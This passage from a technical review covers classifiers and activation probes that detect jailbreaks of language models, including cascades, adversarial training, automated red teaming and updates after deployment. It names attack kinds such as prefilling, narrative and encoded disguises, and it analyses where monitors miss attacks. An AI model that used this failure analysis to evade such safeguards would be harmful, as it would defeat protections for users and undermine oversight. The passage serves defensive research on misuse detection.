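Another remedy is to give no request to an unprotected model, even if the estimator considers it safe. Fang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SafeThinker*, published in January, built such a system. A small classifier on the model's last layer, the gateway, estimates the probabilities that a request is harmful and that it is safe. If the two differ by more than 0.7, the gateway is confident. Assuming that they add up to 1, this means a probability of harm above 85% or below 15%. The gateway then chooses one of three routes:

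- SafeThinker refuses requests that are confidently harmful, using a fixed message.
- A hardened copy of the model answers requests that are confidently safe.
- For uncertain requests, the original model and the hardened copy choose the first two tokens together. If their predictions differ too much, the hardened copy chooses alone.

Fang and colleagues made the hardened copy mainly to resist prefilling attacks, in which the attacker supplies the opening words of a harmful answer and the model continues from there. These attacks often work because many models refuse in the first few words or not at all. The gateway also rates many of them as safe. To train the copy, they used 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. In about half the training cases, the copy was given up to 100 tokens of the harmful answer and had to learn to break off and refuse.

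They then removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. The table gives attack success rates on Llama-3-8B, as judged by another language model. The ranges for prefilling cover openings of 10, 20 and 40 tokens.

| Version | Prefilling | Nested fictional scenarios | Encoded or obfuscated requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 68.5% to 81.5% | 23.0% | 17.8% |
| Original model answers "safe" requests | 38.0% to 43.3% | 8.6% | 1.2% |
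| Original model answers uncertain requests | 35.8% to 43.6% | 21.9% | 16.6% |
| Hardened copy answers everything | 0.6% | 6.6% | 3.8% |
| Joint decoding for everything | 5.8% to 7.9% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Full SafeThinker | 3.3% to 5.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

When the original model answered the requests that the gateway classified as safe, about 38% to 43% of prefilling attacks succeeded. When the hardened copy answered them instead, only 3.3% to 5.5% succeeded, even though the gateway was unchanged and made the same mistakes.

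Using the hardened copy for everything was even better against prefilling, at 0.6%, but it did worse than the full system on some other attacks, including nested fictional scenarios (6.6% against 0.0%), perhaps because its training concentrated on prefilling. Joint decoding for everything came close to the full system on every attack in the table, so the main reasons to use a gateway are to save computation and preserve the quality of ordinary answers. The full system scored 6.39 out of 10 on a test of conversation quality, compared with 6.56 for the unprotected model.

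The number of attacks the gateway misses still depends on how confident it must be to call a request safe. In a test on Qwen2.5-7B with 100 attacks from one automated method, it confidently called 18 of them safe when the required difference was 0.6, two at 0.7 and none at 0.8. But in another test, it sent all 1,572 harmless database questions to the uncertain route at 0.8 and none at 0.7.

The hardened copy limits the damage from a miss only if it detects the attack on its own. On the larger Qwen2.5-14B, SafeThinker reduced the success rate of prefilling attacks from about 32% to between 11.5% and 13.6%, a much smaller improvement than on Llama-3-8B.

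### A low first threshold and a combined score

Anthropic's system, Constitutional Classifiers++, keeps the cascade but makes the first stage easier to trigger. A probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout each exchange. If its score passes a low threshold, the system calls a second classifier, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, that Cunningham and colleagues fine-tuned to read the exchange as text. In the live-traffic test, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and fewer than one in 100 of those ended in a flag. A false alarm by the probe leads only to a second check, and the system runs so few of these that it needs much less computation than it would to run a text classifier on every exchange.

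The second classifier does not simply overrule the probe. The system combines their logits:

final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

Suppose the probe's threshold is a logit of −3 and the system flags an exchange when the final logit is above 0. These thresholds and the logits below are invented.

| Probe logit | Classifier logit | Final logit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | −1.25 | Not flagged: the classifier cancels the probe's alarm |
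| −2 | 5 | 1.15 | Flagged, although the probe alone leaned toward safe |
| −5 | 9 | Not computed | Missed: the classifier never runs |

In the last row, the combined logit would have been 1.3, enough to flag the exchange. A low threshold makes such cases rarer but cannot eliminate them. When they occur, the probe may still flag the exchange at a later token.

Combining scores helps only if the two classifiers make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues tested this on their collection of red-teaming exchanges, with every system set to refuse 0.1% of a public set of chatbot conversations. The probe combined with the small text classifier let through fewer attacks than either alone, and fewer than two text classifiers combined. This result and the relatively weak agreement between probe and text-classifier scores mentioned earlier suggest that the errors are partly independent, even though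 all the classifiers learned from similar data. The researchers chose the best weights using the same exchanges they used for the comparison, which favors the combinations, but equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the small classifier.

Participants could also earn up to $35,000 for attacking the complete systems. They looked for a single method that would get Claude to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it obtained answers to more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

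| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage cascade of text classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |
| Cascade with a probe as first stage | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 |

The attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system with the probe. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find, and no attack method got the model to answer all eight questions in half the detail of an unprotected model. Adding the probe as a low-compute first stage therefore did not make the system noticeably easier to break. It would have if the probe had missed many attacks that the text classifier could catch.

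The results are weaker evidence that the newest system is safer than the others. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average and, if the attempts were independent, would have had about a 12% chance of producing one or none. The researchers also changed some of the questions and rewards between tests, and the systems protected different Claude models. Most of the attempts were steps in developing an attack rather than complete attacks, so the rates are not miss rates.

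Skilled attackers outside the paid program found methods that worked across the questions against the earlier two-stage cascade, though they needed a lot of effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues also found that software bugs could act as effective jailbreaks. Even a perfect classifier gives no protection if a bug in the surrounding software stops its classification from taking effect, so they recommend testing the whole chain from the model's activations to the answer the user receives.

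## Adversarial training of the estimator

Adversarial training aims to make an estimator's misses rarer, whereas the systems in the previous section limit the damage they cause. The developer searches for harmful exchanges that the current estimator scores as safe, then trains the estimator on them. Unlike updating from live traffic, this does not depend on real users exposing the weak points first.

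### The objective

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over a fixed collection of exchanges. Adversarial training minimizes the average loss over the worst version of each exchange that an attacker could produce:

minimize over θ: the average over (x, y) of [the maximum over x′ in A(x) of loss(f(x′; θ), y)]

Here x is an exchange, y is its label, θ is the estimator's weights, and f(x′; θ) is the score the estimator gives to x′. A(x) is the set of versions of x that keep the same label, such as every disguised version of a harmful request. The objective is called min-max because the attacker maximizes the loss and the developer minimizes it.

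Suppose a harmful request can be worded in three ways, which the estimator scores at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.05. The losses are 0.11, 0.51 and 3.00. If the training data contains only the first wording, ordinary training hardly changes the weights. Adversarial training trains the estimator on the third wording, whose loss is nearly 30 times that of the first.

No one can calculate the maximum loss for text, because the number of possible wordings is practically unlimited. Developers instead use the wording with the highest loss that a search finds, and the true maximum is at least as high. A low loss after adversarial training therefore shows only that the search found no wording with a higher loss.

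### The training loop

In practice, adversarial training is a loop:

1. Attackers, either people or programs, search for harmful exchanges that the current estimator scores as safe.
2. Reviewers check that each exchange they find is really harmful.
3. Labelers mark the exchange, or the harmful parts of it.
4. The developer adds harmless exchanges that resemble the new attacks.
5. The developer retrains the estimator on the old and new examples together.
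6. The developer sets a new threshold using separate data, because retraining changes the scores.
7. The attackers search again, this time against the new estimator.

The check in step 2 matters because disguising a request can remove the harm. When Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite cyberattack requests as narratives, they used an automated judge to confirm that the answers were still harmful. An automated search can also find prompts that meet a poor definition of success without being real attacks. Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to improve their attacks. AlphaEvolve sometimes produced prompts so long that they crashed the servers, because the scoring rule counted a missing answer as a success.

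For step 4, the same researchers used harmless security questions that look like attacks, such as a request to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach exploited a known software flaw. Without such examples, the estimator could learn to flag the whole topic.

The new search in step 7 is also needed to measure progress. Before an estimator is trained on a collection of its own misses, it misses every example by definition, and after training it will probably catch most of them. Neither result shows how often it will miss new attacks.

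The most useful examples are exchanges that get past both the estimator and the language model. A search against only one of them may produce many attempts that the other stops, because the estimator already catches the attack or the model refuses the request.

### Changing activations instead of text

A developer training a probe can also skip the search for new wordings and alter the activations directly. Let h be the activations for a harmful exchange, and let δ be a change whose length is at most ε. A linear probe gives the altered activations the logit

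w·(h + δ) + b = s + w·δ

where s is the original logit. The worst change points directly against w and lowers the logit by ε × ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the list of weights. If ‖w‖ = 2 and ε = 1, a logit of 1.5 falls to −0.5, and the score falls from 0.82 to 0.38.

Training on these altered activations requires no search, but the formula contains no information about real disguises. It penalizes large weights and favors probes that score harmful exchanges well above the threshold. In Doda's experiments, the activations of missed jailbreaks differed from those of harmless prompts mostly in directions that the probe did not read, and this method provides no examples of those directions. The method may also protect the probe against activations that no prompt can produce.

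The idea of altering activations comes from latent adversarial training, which Casper and colleagues proposed for language models in 2024. An optimizer changes the model's activations to make bad behavior more likely, while the developer trains the model to behave well anyway. The developer does not need to know which prompt would cause the failure. Later that year, Sheshadri and colleagues introduced a targeted version that pushes the activations toward a particular harmful behavior.

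Both of these methods train the language model rather than an estimator. Developers can also train the language model on attacks written as text. Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* describes a loop in which one model generates attacks and the developer fine-tunes a model on them to make it more robust to similar ones. Training the language model changes its activations, so a probe that worked before may need retraining. A separate probe can be trained without changing the language model's answers.

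Other models can also do the developer's part of the work. In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, Skye and Eam (2026) gave an AI agent 12 hours to retrain a version of Gemma whose tendency to refuse had been removed. The agent could test its attempts repeatedly on 338 questions, but the researchers used another 337 to test only the version it finally chose. If the agent could also test repeatedly on the second set, it might improve its score there without making the model safer on new questions.

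### The 2022 injury classifier

Redwood Research tested adversarial training on a much simpler problem in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022). The researchers built a filter for a language model that read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote the next one. The filter had to reject any new sentence that introduced an injury to a character. Injuries stood in for catastrophic failures because people without special training can recognize them. The filter was a text classifier with 304 million parameters, so it was closer to a guard model than to a probe.

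The researchers first trained a baseline classifier on 166,210 labeled snippets, each consisting of an excerpt and its continuation. About 10% contained injuries. They then collected three sets of attacks:

- Contractors wrote snippets by hand that they believed contained an injury but that the classifier scored below 0.05. This produced 1,492 training examples.
- GPT-3 paraphrased the handwritten snippets, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that the classifier accepted. This produced 12,514 examples.
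- Contractors rewrote snippets with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the score. This produced 4,904 examples.

The researchers trained a new classifier after adding each set. Each time, they removed an equal number of ordinary snippets so that later classifiers would not benefit from having more data.

For the final tests, the researchers chose the lowest threshold that did not noticeably reduce the quality of the stories. This threshold was about 0.2% for all four classifiers. They then tested the classifiers on about 100,000 new snippets that were not written as attacks.

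| Training data | Injuries missed | Harmless snippets rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 of 2,447 | 25.5% |
| Handwritten attacks added | 3 of 2,447 | 27.0% |
| Paraphrases added | 2 of 2,447 | 27.8% |
| Tool-assisted attacks added | 2 of 2,447 | 24.5% |

Adversarial training made no visible difference on ordinary snippets, but this test could hardly have detected an improvement because the baseline already missed fewer than 0.1% of injuries. With 2 misses in 2,447, the upper 95% limit on the miss rate is about 0.26%, so even a test this large cannot rank the classifiers.

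The low miss rates also depended on a high false-positive rate, with the filter rejecting a quarter of harmless sentences. This did little damage in story generation, because the generator can write another sentence whenever one is rejected, but a chat service that blocked a quarter of its harmless requests would be unusable.

Adversarial training made it slower for people to find failures in the classifier. Without the tool, contractors needed an average of 20 minutes to find a failure in the baseline classifier and 44 minutes to find one in the final classifier. With the tool, they needed 13 and 26 minutes. At those rates, a contractor using the tool for eight hours would still find about 18 failures in the final classifier, compared with about 37 in the baseline.

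Ziegler and colleagues also tested each classifier on tool-assisted attacks that contractors had made against the others. The later classifiers missed fewer of the attacks aimed at earlier ones. Attacks aimed at the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so the training probably didn't introduce most of its remaining weaknesses.

The remaining failures also seemed less serious. In a sample of ten attacks on each classifier, the worst one against the baseline mentioned a character losing a hand, while the worst one against the final classifier only implied that a character's father had died. But this difference was partly due to how the contractors searched. When the researchers ran their own attacks using different strategies, they found more serious failures, including some that involved direct injuries.

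### Automated attackers

Ziegler and colleagues tried to train a language model to find failures, but the attempt failed. Automated attackers have since improved greatly. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that could find jailbreaks for its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. According to *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company reached this goal in October with an automated system.

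Anthropic presented a system called Anvil in November. A Chinese news report, 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), gives some of its results. In one bug bounty for a biosecurity classifier, human testers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a severe jailbreak for one of eight test questions. Anvil found more severe jailbreaks than the human testers in 23 of 24 biosecurity comparisons and matched them in the other. It also broke the safeguards in all 24 combinations of cybersecurity task and model, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours.

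These results show that Anvil is good at finding attacks, which would make it useful for the first step of the loop. They do not measure how much a classifier improves after training on those attacks.

Reflection AI used automated red teaming to produce training data for its cyber probe. The developers wrote harmful and harmless objectives for an attacking agent, based on a list of attack and defense techniques. The agent tried to get a target model to carry out each objective in a real or simulated computer environment. It could change its approach after a refusal or return to an earlier point in the conversation. These conversations made up about a third of the probe's training set, and the rest came from recorded deployment conversations and material from outside vendors.

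Alfano and colleagues compared the attacking agent with PAIR, an older method that repeatedly revises a prompt. They tested both methods on the same 100 harmful objectives against the model Beam. The agent achieved half of the objectives within 30 queries per objective, while PAIR needed 131. After 256 queries, the agent had achieved 84% and PAIR 54%.

In this comparison, an attack succeeded if Beam gave a harmful response, whether or not the probe would have flagged it. Training on such attacks is therefore weaker than the min-max objective, which requires training on the examples that the probe gets most wrong.

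### Training the same probe with and without adversarial requests

Alfano and colleagues also tested how much the style of the training requests matters. They trained one probe on conversations with direct requests and another on conversations with adversarial ones, using the same probe design and similar amounts of data. They scored how well each probe located harmful chunks at false-positive rates up to 10%, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On adversarial test conversations, the probe trained on direct requests scored 0.910 and the one trained on adversarial requests scored 0.917. On direct test conversations, they scored 0.935 and 0.934 respectively.

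Adversarial requests therefore helped very little. One possible reason is that the attacks were designed to get past Beam and may not have hidden much from the probe. Another is that harmful assistance, which makes up most of the harmful chunks, may look much the same however the user asks for it. Doda's last-token probes, which also learned only from plain requests, did far worse on disguised ones, so adversarial data may help other designs more.

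The source of the conversations mattered much more. The researchers trained the probe either on conversations from their own red-teaming campaign alone or on a mixture of similar size that included deployment and vendor conversations.

| Training data | Score on new red-teaming conversations | Score on deployment and vendor conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Red teaming only | 0.937 | 0.698 |
| Mixture | 0.930 | 0.836 |

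The probe trained only on red-teaming conversations did well on new conversations from the same campaign but poorly elsewhere. Training on a mixture of data raised the probe's score on deployment and vendor conversations by 0.138 and lowered its score on red-teaming conversations by 0.007. Two other probe designs showed the same pattern.

Even after training on the full mixture, the final probe did better on the red-teaming data than on deployment data. At the looser setting, it missed 2.2% of the harmful conversations from the red-teaming campaign and 7.5% of those from deployment. At the stricter setting, it missed 7.9% and 27.3%. A developer who tested only on conversations from the same automated attacker would have underestimated the miss rate in deployment by a factor of about three.

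### The replay of recorded attacks

The attacks that Alfano and colleagues replayed against Beam came from Shade, an automated red-teaming agent from the company Gray Swan. Shade had made 15,507 attempts, 1,282 of them successful, to get Beam to carry out 88 harmful behaviors.

At its looser setting, the probe flagged 1,171 of the successes before Beam began its answer and another 24 during the answer. That left 87, so the rate of unflagged success fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. If the system could act only on flags raised before the answer, the rate would have been 0.72%.

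The result looks less reassuring when counted by behavior, because a persistent attacker needs only one attempt to work. Without the probe, Shade succeeded at least once on 77 of the 88 behaviors. With the probe, at least one unflagged success remained for 16 behaviors, or 18% of the 88. Shade averaged about 176 attempts per behavior.

Shade had no feedback from the probe. An attacker with that feedback could concentrate on variations of the 87 successes that went unflagged. The attacks may also have been easier to detect than those of an unfamiliar opponent, because Gray Swan supplied some of the probe's training data.

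The replay compares Beam with and without the probe. It does not show how much of the improvement came from adversarial training, because the researchers did not replay the attacks against a probe trained without red-teaming data.

### Attacks outside the training data

Adversarial training may have a large gap to close. Kramár and colleagues used narrative attacks only for testing, and their selected probe missed 42.46% of them, about twice the share that Gemini 2.5 Flash missed. Most of the attacks were easy to create, since Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote each one in a single step. The researchers had first tried a more complicated method that revised the attacks using feedback, but it was not significantly better.

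Other probes missed fewer of these attacks, although the developers had not trained them on any either.

| Classifier | Narrative attacks missed | Harmless security questions flagged | Harmless multi-turn conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling means with attention (selected) | 42.46% | 6.71% | 11.48% |
| Trained with rolling windows, used with a maximum | 22.97% | 12.75% | 11.48% |
| Linear probe with a moving average | 14.15% | 16.78% | 75.41% |
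| Trained with attention, used with a maximum | 3.94% | 17.45% | 70.49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 20.65% | 14.09% | 19.67% |

The two probes with the lowest miss rates flagged most of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security, so they would be of little use in practice. The probe in the second row missed about as many narrative attacks as Gemini 2.5 Flash and raised fewer false alarms on both kinds of security conversation. A better probe design can therefore reduce misses on unfamiliar attacks without adversarial training, though a miss rate of 23% is still high.

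Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks. They also cite recent work arguing that doing so is extremely difficult and may be impossible. Because they did not train on the narrative attacks, their results do not show whether adversarial training would have helped against those attacks.

### Why the range of attacks matters

Adversarial training can only correct the misses that the search finds. Suppose there are five kinds of disguise. The search finds four, and training on them lowers the miss rate on each to 2%. The search never finds the fifth, and the estimator still misses 40% of those cases. On a test with equal numbers of all five, the miss rate is 9.6%. But an attacker who discovers the fifth kind can use it every time, and the estimator will miss 40% of those attempts.

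Kramár and colleagues' two attention probes show how unevenly new training data can help. One was trained only on shorter prompts, while the other was also trained on very long ones.

| | Without long prompts | With long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Long attacks missed | 87.88% | 1.34% |
| Short attacks missed | 9.98% | 9.40% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 35.91% | 29.34% |
| Narrative attacks missed | 43.39% | 35.50% |
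| Publicly known jailbreaks missed | 2.40% | 3.33% |
| Harmless long prompts flagged | 0.0% | 1.17% |
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.3% | 0.6% |

Training on the long prompts nearly eliminated misses on long attacks but reduced misses on other kinds much less. The researchers did not find these prompts by searching for the probe's mistakes, so this was not adversarial training in the strict sense. Training on attacks found that way may help just as unevenly. In the 2022 study, training on one kind of attack gave some protection against another, but all the attacks involved the same narrow task and similar contractors.

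### How adversarial training can cause false alarms

Training on disguised attacks can teach an estimator to flag the disguise. Suppose the training set contains 1,000 harmful requests written as stories and only 10 harmless ones. An estimator that recognizes stories but cannot tell harmful ones from harmless ones minimizes its loss by giving every story a score of 0.99 (1,000 ÷ 1,010). It would then catch the attacks in the training set but also flag novelists' harmless requests. If the developer adds another 990 harmless stories, the best score based on format alone falls to 0.5, and the estimator has to use the content to do better.

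The checking step of the loop can supply some of these harmless examples. In the 2022 study, labelers judged that many of the supposed attacks contained no injury, so about two thirds of the examples the researchers added to the training set were harmless. This may be why the false-positive rate did not rise, although the researchers also chose a separate threshold for each classifier.

Reflection AI's probe can wrongly flag harmless conversations from an adversarial source. At the looser setting, it flagged 2.5% of the harmless conversations from the company's own red-teaming campaign and 19.3% of those from Gray Swan. The Gray Swan figure is imprecise, with a standard error of 8.6 percentage points.

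## Updating the estimator after deployment

Some attacks will appear only after release, however thorough the search for them beforehand. The operator can then update the estimator on cases it got wrong. This helps only with misses that someone notices, and most go unnoticed.

### The update cycle

An update usually has four steps:

1. The operator notices a suspected miss, for example through a customer's complaint.
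2. As in adversarial training, reviewers confirm and label it, and the developer generates variants and similar harmless exchanges and updates the estimator on them.
3. The developer tests the new version on the new kind of attack, on older attacks and on ordinary traffic, and resets the threshold.
4. The operator releases the new version or keeps the old one. If problems appear after release, the operator rolls back.

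Because the examples come from real use, they show what people actually try, but the harm may already have happened.

### One case at a time or in batches

In strict online learning, the estimator's weights change after every labeled case. Many systems described as continually learning instead use periodic retraining, in which the developer collects new cases and then trains a new version on the old and new cases together.

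For a linear probe that reads an exchange's average activations x, an online update has the form

new w = w + η × (y − p) × x

where y is the label, p is the probe's score and η controls the size of the step. A confident miss has y = 1 and p near 0, so it changes the weights a lot. A confident catch hardly changes them.

The same update also changes the logit of every other exchange x′, by η × (y − p) × (x·x′). Suppose a disguised harmful request has a logit of −3, and η × (x·x) = 2. Two updates on this request raise its logit to 0.4 and its score from 0.05 to 0.60. If a harmless request in the same disguise has a logit of −2, and x·x′ is 80% as large as x·x, the same two updates raise its logit to 0.7 and its score from 0.12 to 0.67. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe now flags both the harmful request and the harmless one.

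Updates can also cause forgetting, in which the estimator loses some of what it learned earlier. An update on a harmless exchange lowers the scores of harmful exchanges with similar activations, so the estimator may start missing attacks it used to catch. Retraining on old and new examples together reduces forgetting, and the developer can test the result before release. But attackers can keep using a new method until the developer releases the retrained estimator.

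### Why misses rarely get labels

Reviewers normally read the exchanges that the estimator flags. They discover its false alarms but not its misses, because a missed exchange looks like ordinary traffic. Under the update rule above, a flagged exchange that turns out to be harmful changes the weights little, because its score is already high. A false alarm has a high score and a label of 0, so it pushes scores down. An estimator that learns only from flagged exchanges may therefore raise fewer false alarms over time but miss more attacks.

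Learning theorists call this problem apple tasting. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) describes a grower who can find out whether an apple is bad only by tasting it, but can't sell an apple that has been tasted. It gives spam filtering as a practical example. In the formal version from *Apple Tasting* (2023), the learner receives the true label only when it predicts 1, which here means "harmful".

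*Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) proves that any class of rules learnable in the easiest standard setting, where the learner sees every label, remains learnable with one-sided labels. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) studies learners that choose which case to examine next. In both papers, the learner can predict "harmful" to see a label, but a service that did so often would bother many harmless users.

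Checking some unflagged cases at random is a less disruptive way to get the missing labels. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) uses an older algorithm called STAP to do this for a classifier that predicts when a cheap source of labels will disagree with an expert. The researchers had to check more cases when one class was much rarer than the other, and the imbalance in misuse detection is extreme.

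### Searching the unflagged traffic

In the earlier example of a service with 1,000 harmful requests among 10 million, the estimator misses 7 harmful requests per million requests. A random audit of 10,000 unflagged exchanges finds 0.07 misses on average (10,000 × 7 ÷ 1,000,000), so about 93% of such audits find none.

An audit that finds no misses is also weak evidence that the estimator works. If the audit covers 10,000 exchanges, the upper 95% confidence limit is about 300 misses per million. The estimator catches 93 harmful requests per million, so its miss rate could be as high as 76% (300 ÷ 393), although the true rate in the example is 7%.

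Auditors can find more misses by focusing on exchanges that score just below the threshold. Suppose the highest-scoring 1% of unflagged exchanges, 10,000 in all, contain 4 of the 7 misses. Reading all of them finds those 4, while a random sample of the same size would find 0.07 on average. Repeating this audit won't find the other 3, because their scores are too low.

Part of the audit should therefore stay random. The operator can still estimate the total number of misses from a mixed audit by giving each miss it finds a weight of

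1 ÷ (the probability that the audit would select that exchange)

If auditors read one exchange in 1,000 from a group, each miss they find there counts as 1,000 misses in the estimate. The estimate is very uncertain when it depends on one or two such misses.

A second detector can search all the traffic. If it flags 60% of the first estimator's misses and 0.1% of harmless exchanges, reviewers will read about 1,000 of every million exchanges and find about four misses.

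| Method | Misses it tends to find | Misses it leaves unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Random audit | Common ones of any kind | Most rare ones |
| Audit weighted toward high scores | Those just below the threshold | Those that the estimator confidently scored as safe |
| Second detector | Those that only the first estimator overlooks | Those that both overlook |
| User reports | Those that upset a user or harm a customer | Those where the user wanted the harmful answer |
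| Outside red team | Those that skilled attackers think of | Attacks that no one on the team tried |

User reports and red teaming give little information about how often the estimator misses risks. A red team may find a serious failure that no ordinary user has encountered.

### AdaptiveGuard

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, use unusual prompts as a sign of possible misses. Their guard model is a fine-tuned version of GPT-2 with 137 million parameters. For each prompt, it averages its own activations in the second-to-last layer to get a list of numbers f, and measures how far f is from the average for safe training prompts and from the average for unsafe ones:

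distance to class c = √[(f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)]

Here μ_c is the average activation for class c, and Σ describes how the training activations vary together. A difference counts for less in directions where the training prompts vary a lot. If the smaller of the two distances exceeds that of 99% of the training prompts, the system treats the prompt as unusual and updates the guard model on it. The updates use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones.

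The researchers tested ten kinds of jailbreak, and the detector flagged 95.5% of the prompts as unusual. For each kind, they held out 50 prompts for testing and updated the guard model on the rest, one at a time. The guard model reached its best defense rate, the share of held-out jailbreaks it labeled unsafe, after a median of two updates and at most 38. Llama Guard, updated in the same way, took a median of four.

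Two updates may have been enough because many of these jailbreaks put every request into the same template. Every update prompt was unsafe, so the guard model could succeed just by learning to flag the template. The tests included no harmless requests in the same formats.

To measure forgetting, Yang and colleagues tested the guard model on 954 ordinary prompts, 640 of them unsafe, after each update. They used the F1 score, which both misses and false alarms reduce:

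F1 = 2 × true positives ÷ (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

With LoRA, the median F1 was 85% after the final update and varied by no more than 0.4 percentage points across the updates. When the researchers updated all the weights instead, F1 was 80%.

If unsafe prompts count as positives, a classifier that flagged all 954 prompts would have an F1 of 2 × 640 ÷ (2 × 640 + 314), or 80%. The LoRA version scored only five points above this baseline. The fully updated version caught every jailbreak, but it may have done so by flagging nearly every prompt.

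Live traffic would also contain many unusual but harmless prompts. The detector's reported precision implies that it fired on about 3.5% of the ordinary test prompts. At that rate, a service with 10 million requests would get about 350,000 triggers from ordinary prompts, and someone would have to label them before the guard model could safely learn from them.

### A guardrail updated in production

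The Chinese company Sangfor uses a guard model with 1.7 billion parameters that it updates in response to live traffic. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, SESG, which uses periodic retraining and handles new jailbreak techniques and new categories of harm.

Sangfor's security team collects new techniques from client feedback, red teaming and published research. New categories come mainly from customers, such as a bank that reports requests for help with gambling. To find categories that no one has reported, the system also measures how far each conversation is in meaning from its ten nearest training examples, and groups the most distant conversations into clusters. People review a cluster for a new harm only once it has at least 30 members, so a rare kind of miss may never form a cluster large enough to be reviewed.

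After a person confirms the threat, other language models generate roughly 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. For a new category, the harmless examples cover the same topic as the harmful ones. The system then tests the current guard model on each example eight times. It keeps every example the model got wrong or was unsure about, and only some of the easy ones.

In each round, the system trains a new model from the original base model, using the examples kept from all rounds. It releases the new version if its F1 on the new threat is at least 95 out of 100 and its F1 on every earlier threat has dropped by no more than 5 points. If F1 on the new threat is below 90, the system generates new data. In other cases, it tries to repair the model with reinforcement learning. After two failures, it passes the threat to people.

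The table shows F1 scores for the six threats that the researchers studied in detail, in the order in which the system learned them.

| Threat | Original model | Just before its round | Just after its round | After all six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| Misinformation about territorial sovereignty | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
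| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Requests disguised with mathematical symbols | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

The guard model kept nearly all of what it had learned about earlier threats, so retraining on all the data seems to prevent forgetting. But it improved little on each threat until the round devoted to it, and after five rounds its score on requests disguised with mathematical symbols was still below 70.

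F1 also doesn't show which kind of error decreased. On gambling, the miss rate fell from 57.4% to 1.1%. On role play, the original model missed only 2.6% of harmful requests, but it flagged 66.9% of harmless ones. The update cut the false alarm rate to 1.7% and left the miss rate almost unchanged. A release rule that uses F1 alone could approve a version that misses more harmful requests but raises fewer false alarms.

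The system handled 14 of 15 new threats in production between April and June 2026, and took 16 to 24 hours for each threat in the study. It failed on an attack in a language that the models writing its training data handle poorly. It also covers only single requests or single exchanges, so it doesn't address harm that builds up over several turns.

Ming and colleagues also tested AdaptiveGuard on their six threats. Its detector never flagged the two kinds of misinformation, because they looked like ordinary text, so the guard model never learned them. An operator can find some misses by looking for unusual form, but not harmful requests in plain language.

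### SISF

*A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models* (Slater, 2025) describes the Self-Improving Safety Framework (SISF), which adds external rules instead of retraining a classifier. A fast input filter applies learned policies to the user's prompt. If the filter allows the prompt, the language model answers, and GPT-4o checks the answer before the user receives it. If GPT-4o finds the answer harmful, the system blocks it and GPT-4 Turbo writes a new policy for the input filter.

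A policy either matches a pattern of words or measures how similar a prompt is in meaning to the one that caused the problem. Slater had the system learn from 260 harmful requests, which produced 159 policies. He then froze the policies and tested them on 260 other requests from the same dataset. The policies intercepted 178 of these (68.5%), GPT-4o stopped another 81, and one got through both.

The system's low attack success rate therefore depends mainly on GPT-4o. Slater acknowledges that the rate would remain low without the learned policies, which are meant to stop attacks sooner and with less computation. On their own, the policies missed 31.5% of the new requests. The new requests were all direct, so the result does not show how well the policies handle disguised ones.

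SISF largely avoids the problem of missing labels because GPT-4o evaluates every exchange that the input filter allows. This requires a second check on all that traffic, including harmless requests. Any harmful answer that GPT-4o misses reaches the user and produces no policy.

The policies can also be too broad. One matches words such as "teach", "kids" and "gun" when they appear close together, so it would also match a parent's question about how to teach kids gun safety. The frozen policies falsely flagged 2.31% of harmless requests. Slater warns that attackers could provoke overly broad policies to make the system block legitimate users, but did not test this. Operators can review policies and switch them off.

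### What updating a probe would require

AdaptiveGuard and Sangfor's guardrail are guard models, and SISF's policies are rules outside any model, so results from these systems do not show that the same methods work for probes.

A probe can learn to detect a new kind of attack only if the activations it reads differ between that attack and harmless requests. In Doda's tests, making a last-token probe wider did not reliably help it catch disguised requests, so a developer may have to change which tokens the probe reads as well as its training data. A probe is small enough to train from scratch on all past examples, which should limit forgetting. But the developer has to keep the examples as text, because activations saved from an old version of the language model may not match those of the new one.

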